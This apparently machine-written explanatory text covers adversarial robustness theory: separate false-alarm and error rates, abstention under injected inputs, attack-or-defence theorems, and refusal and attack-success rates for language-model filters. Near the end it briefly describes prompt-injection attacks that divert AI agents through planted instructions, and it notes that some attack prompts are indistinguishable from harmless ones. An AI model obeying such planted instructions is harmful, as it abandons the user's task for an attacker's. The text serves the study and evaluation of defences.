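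## Reporting false alarms and missed attacks as separate rates

A single score for a classifier that can flag inputs has to set the weight of a false alarm relative to a wrong label. Reporting two rates leaves that choice to the classifier's users. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier flags, and the accepted-error rate is the share of the attacker's inputs that it mislabels without flagging. A classifier that flags everything has an accepted-error rate of 0% but a false-alarm rate of 100%, which shows that it is a poor defence.

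Separate rates also make sense when the attacker's inputs are not small changes to ordinary ones, because there is no original input to compare with and no perturbation budget to set.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of such inputs. Spammers get explicit images past automatic detectors by making visible changes, such as covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19, even though nobody is attacking it.

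In their model, ordinary inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from a distribution Q, which can be anything. A fixed function f gives the correct label of every input, so a wrong label is one that is wrong for the test input itself, as under the error-region definition. The learner sees labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. With high probability, it must produce a classifier for which

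Pr[flag on an input from P] + Pr[accepted wrong label on an input from Q] ≤ ε.

Neither rate can then exceed ε.

The definition sets no fixed limit on how many inputs from Q a classifier may flag, because flagging all of them may be right if they are unlike anything in the training data. But the flag rate on Q is at most the flag rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn P into Q. If a classifier flags 1% of ordinary inputs and an attacker controls 20% of the test inputs, it flags at most 21% of all test inputs.

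The sum of the two rates can fall below standard risk. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of ordinary inputs and mislabels another 2%, so its standard risk is 7%. If the inputs from Q are easy and the classifier accepts and mislabels only 1% of them, the sum is 6%. This can happen because Q is one particular source of inputs, not necessarily the worst one. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to also control standard risk by running the learner on an equal mixture of inputs from P and Q with half the permitted ε. The false-alarm rate and the wrong-label rates on both P and Q then add up to at most ε, and this total includes the standard risk.

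### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs

If a fixed classifier mislabels even one input without flagging it, an attacker can submit that input every time, making the accepted-error rate 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner the whole unlabelled test set before it decides what to flag.

Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval on a line and 0 elsewhere, and every training example has the label 0. The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, but the training examples don't determine which one, and an attacker could put every test input inside the interval. A learner with access to the test inputs can flag every gap containing more than k of them and label everything else 0. It makes at most k errors, because the whole interval lies in one gap. It also flags few ordinary inputs, because a gap containing many ordinary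 test inputs would probably have contained a training example.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to other classes of functions:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many unflagged test inputs, amounting to more than a share ε of the test set.
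3. If there is one, flag every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each repetition flags more than a share ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε of them.

The accepted-error rate is low because the correct function f is a candidate for c. f agrees with h on every training example, so if h had accepted errors on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the algorithm would not have stopped. The false-alarm rate is low because the algorithm never flags a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

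This works even against an attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm. The attacker receives n ordinary test inputs and may replace any number of them with anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted-error rate on the resulting test set and the flag rate on the original inputs are both at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals.

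With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the limit on each rate is about 5.9%. Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 4.6 million training examples and as many test inputs. When test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, the error falls roughly in proportion to d/n instead of the square root of d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes this square-root rate is unavoidable if test inputs can be arbitrary.

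This method could work for a website that checks a day's images in one batch, but not for a car that has to read a road sign immediately. The false-alarm rate is also an average, so the flags may fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs, where commercial systems have been much less accurate on dark-skinned faces.

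### Abstaining when an attacker injects inputs

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that must respond to each input as it arrives. Each of the T rounds goes as follows.

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it does not, the input is a random draw from the ordinary distribution.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and either predicts 0 or 1 or abstains.
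3. The learner finds out the correct label.

The attacker chooses inputs but cannot falsify labels. Goel and colleagues count two kinds of error:

- **Mistakes** are wrong predictions in any round.
- **False abstentions** are abstentions in rounds where the attacker injected nothing.

This scoring resembles the two-case rule for flags. But an attacker who injects an input in every round makes false abstentions impossible, so an attack can lower total errors. The guarantees below cover every permitted attacker, including one who never injects anything, so they also limit errors when there is no attack.

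*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where abstaining on injected inputs does no harm. A computer can guess which way a program will branch and start the work early. A wrong guess wastes that work, but without a guess the program runs at its normal speed.

Thresholds on a line show how much abstaining can help. If the learner must always predict, the attacker can keep choosing points between the highest input known to have the label 0 and the lowest known to have the label 1, and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A learner that abstains in this gap never makes a mistake. It abstains on an ordinary input only if that input is closer to the threshold than every earlier one on its side. For the i-th ordinary input, the probability of this is at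 most 2/i, because at most two of the i inputs are the closest on their side, and each of the i inputs is equally likely to have come last. The expected number of false abstentions over T rounds is therefore at most about 2 log T, or 28 in a million rounds.

Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain fails for some classes. Suppose the correct label is 1 only inside a very short interval, and no example has fallen inside it yet. Any new input might be the first, so the learner would always abstain. It has to make some uncertain predictions and learn from its mistakes.

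### If the learner knows the ordinary distribution

The algorithm by Blanchard and colleagues makes sure that every mistake teaches the learner a lot. It keeps a set V of functions that could still be the correct one. Let ρₖ(V) be the probability that functions in V can give k random ordinary inputs every combination of labels. The algorithm measures the remaining uncertainty by

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

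where ρ₀(V) is 1 as long as V is not empty, and the user chooses β.

When an input arrives, the learner works out what Θ would be if the label were 0 and if it were 1. It abstains if both values are more than three quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value.

After a mistake, the correct label is the one with the smaller value, so Θ falls to at most three quarters of what it was. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^d, and it never falls below 1 because the correct function always stays in V. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M × (1 + β)^d must therefore still be at least 1, which gives

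M ≤ d log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

To bound the expected number of false abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues show that the two possible values sum to at most Θ plus an extra amount that averages at most Θ/β over ordinary inputs. The learner abstains only if this extra amount exceeds Θ/2. By Markov's inequality, that happens with probability at most 2/β on each ordinary input, so the expected number is at most 2T/β.

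Over a million rounds with d = 10 and β = T, the algorithm makes at most about 480 mistakes and an expected two false abstentions. The limits for Goel and colleagues' original algorithm are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 false abstentions.

Both algorithms need exact probabilities under the ordinary distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, call this a very strong assumption. Estimating the probabilities directly would take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d.

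### If the learner does not know it

Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the total number of errors can grow in proportion to √T, even when the VC dimension is 1. Their construction divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with inputs from a different distribution. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the attacker has injected the inputs in all the others. The learner cannot tell which block is ordinary, so each abstention has a probability of about 1/√T of being false. The labels are also hard to predict, and on average each prediction is wrong with a probability of at least a constant times 1/√T. Whether the learner abstains or predicts, its expected error in each round is therefore on the order of 1/√T, which adds up to the order of √T over T rounds.

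Goel and colleagues had already given an algorithm that nearly achieves this rate when the VC dimension is 1. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) presents corrections to their argument for unknown distributions. Edelman and Goel later obtained the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a more general method.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, and Blanchard and colleagues improved it in November 2026. The table shows how the limits grow. It omits constant factors, except in the false abstentions for known distributions, and the third row also omits logarithmic factors. The user chooses α, which can be at most 1/3 in the third row and must be below 1 in the fourth.

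| Source | Ordinary distribution | Mistakes | Expected false abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | d² log T | 6d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | d log T | 2 |
| *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* | Unknown | T^(3α) | d²T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | T^α | dT^(1−α) |

The results for unknown distributions assume that the attacker plans all injections in advance. For attackers who adapt to the learner's behaviour, similar guarantees exist only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

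Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, apart from constant factors, no learner can do better than the last row for every class, so fewer mistakes must mean more false abstentions. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 1 and a million rounds, α = 1/2 gives 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 false abstentions, while α = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 false abstentions. The total is far lower for α = 1/2, but a hospital might prefer α = 1/4 if a mistake could kill a patient and an abstention only means asking a second doctor.

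### Comparing flag rates

Gluch and colleagues also treat errors and flags separately, but in their definition a flag doesn't excuse a wrong answer. The defender publishes a model f, which answers every input, and a rule for raising flags, which may depend on secret random bits. The attacker studies both and then sends a batch of inputs. A defence has to meet two requirements:

- The model has a low error rate on ordinary inputs.
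- For every attacker within a given limit on computation, either the model answers the attacker's batch mostly correctly, or the rule flags the batch at a noticeably different rate from an ordinary batch.

An earlier version of this framework, from 2025, required the rule to flag ordinary inputs rarely and attacks often. The new definition sets no limit on how many ordinary inputs the rule flags. Suppose an attacker fools the model on most inputs, and a difference of 5 percentage points counts as noticeable. The two requirements then treat four possible rules as follows.

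| Ordinary inputs flagged | Attacker's inputs flagged | Earlier requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | Met | Met |
| 50% | 60% | Not met | Met |
| 30% | 5% | Not met | Met |
| 100% | 100% | Not met | Not met |

With flag rates of 50% and 60%, a single flag is almost no evidence of whether an input is an attack. But over 400 independent inputs, chance moves the flag rate by only about 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 60% would stand out. Such a rule can detect that an attack is under way but can't identify which inputs belong to it. The earlier requirement is more useful to someone deciding what to do with each input.

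For thresholds, a simple defence meets the new requirement and also flags few ordinary inputs. The defender learns a threshold from ordinary examples and flags every input in the gap between the examples with one label and those with the other. Every input the model mislabels lies in this gap, so the rule flags at least as many of the attacker's inputs as the model gets wrong. Suppose that, with 99% probability, every threshold that fits the examples has an error rate of at most 1%. The rule then flags at most 3% of ordinary inputs on average. If an attacker fools the model on 20% of inputs, the rule flags at least 20% of the attacker's inputs, however much computation the attacker uses.

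### Either an attack or a defence

Not every task has such a defence. In a transferable attack, as Gluch and colleagues define it, every defender within a given limit on computation gets a substantial share of the attacker's inputs wrong and flags them at almost the same rate as ordinary inputs.

One paper proves that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either a transferable attack or a defence. The successful side needs a circuit of size proportional to S, and it beats every opponent whose circuit is somewhat smaller than √S. If S is a trillion gates, the opponents have fewer than a million.

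The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender scores points for correct answers and for a difference in flag rates. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random among about √S circuits of size about √S, so the whole strategy fits in a circuit of size about S. If the defender's best score is low, the attacker's strategy is a transferable attack.

If the score is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and keeps the winning strategy for the flagging rule. A secret coin toss decides whether the rule copies the strategy's flags or flags every input on which the strategy and the model give different answers. If the strategy answers the attacker's inputs correctly and the model does not, the two disagree more often on those inputs than on ordinary ones, so the flag rate changes.

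The guarantees can be weak. For a task that a small enough circuit can learn with an error rate below 1% and 99% confidence, one version of the theorem promises at least one of the following:

- an attack that makes every defender wrong on at least 10% of inputs, with flag rates that differ by less than 1 percentage point;
- a defence that is wrong on less than 25% of any attacker's inputs, or whose flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points.

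If the rule flags about half of all inputs, a difference of 0.005 percentage points would reach twice its standard deviation only with about 400 million inputs. The theorem shows that one side must have an advantage, but it might be too small to use.

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. It can be used to build a task with a transferable attack. Each ordinary input contains a bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can always label ordinary inputs correctly by reading the unencrypted one. An attacker instead encrypts one random bit and pairs it with an unrelated random bit. No computationally bounded defender can do noticeably better than chance at finding the label or at telling whether the two bits match. Cryptography therefore protects the attacker in this task, unlike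 in the signed classifier of Garg and colleagues, where it protected the defender.

The theorem covers only classification, where each input has one correct label. When a model writes text, two different answers may both be good, so a disagreement doesn't show that the model has made an error. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind that, under cryptographic assumptions, has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. It is an open question whether every learnable task of this kind has one or the other at a quadratic gap.

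### Refusals and attack success in language models

A language model can refuse a harmful request, or a separate filter can block the request first. Two rates describe how well these defenses work. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that produce the harmful answer the attacker wanted. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

Suppose an evaluator tests two filters on 1,000 attack prompts and 10,000 harmless requests.

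| | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 (4%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Filter B | 20 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| Refuse everything | 0 (0%) | 10,000 (100%) |

Someone who saw only the attack success rates would prefer filter B to filter A, without knowing that B refuses twelve times as many harmless requests. Both rates depend on the test sets. A filter may refuse very few everyday requests but many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how a poison affects the body.

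Adding the two rates does not give an adversarial risk. Tramèr could add a detector's error rates because each altered image came from an ordinary one, but attack prompts are usually separate texts, not small changes to the harmless requests in the test set. For filter A, the sum of 4% and 0.5% is neither an error rate on any set of inputs nor an upper limit on such a rate.

The average error rate over all prompts would again depend on what share of them were attacks. If 99% were attacks, refusing everything would give an error rate of 1%, compared with about 2% for filter B and 4% for filter A. If half were attacks, refusing everything would give an error rate of 50%, compared with 4% for filter B and 2.25% for filter A.

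Refusals also differ from the flags in earlier sections because a refusal can be the correct answer to an unaltered input. If someone openly asks for help with a serious crime, the model should refuse, even though nobody has tampered with the request.

An evaluator can combine false alarms and missed attacks into a single rate when each attack has a clean original to compare it with. Gluch and colleagues mention attacks on AI agents in which a document or a tool's response contains instructions that divert the agent from its task. An evaluator can run the same task with and without those instructions, and count a failure if the agent refuses or fails the clean version or obeys the attacker in the altered one. This is Tramèr's definition with a different set of permitted changes, and the resulting rate can't be lower than the failure rate on clean tasks.

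Filters may also have a basic limit. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ball and others that, for particular language models, attack prompts can be computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones. Any efficient filter must then block both kinds at almost the same rate. If it blocks 0.5% of the harmless prompts, it also blocks only about 0.5% of these attacks, and to stop half of the attacks it would have to refuse about half of the harmless prompts.
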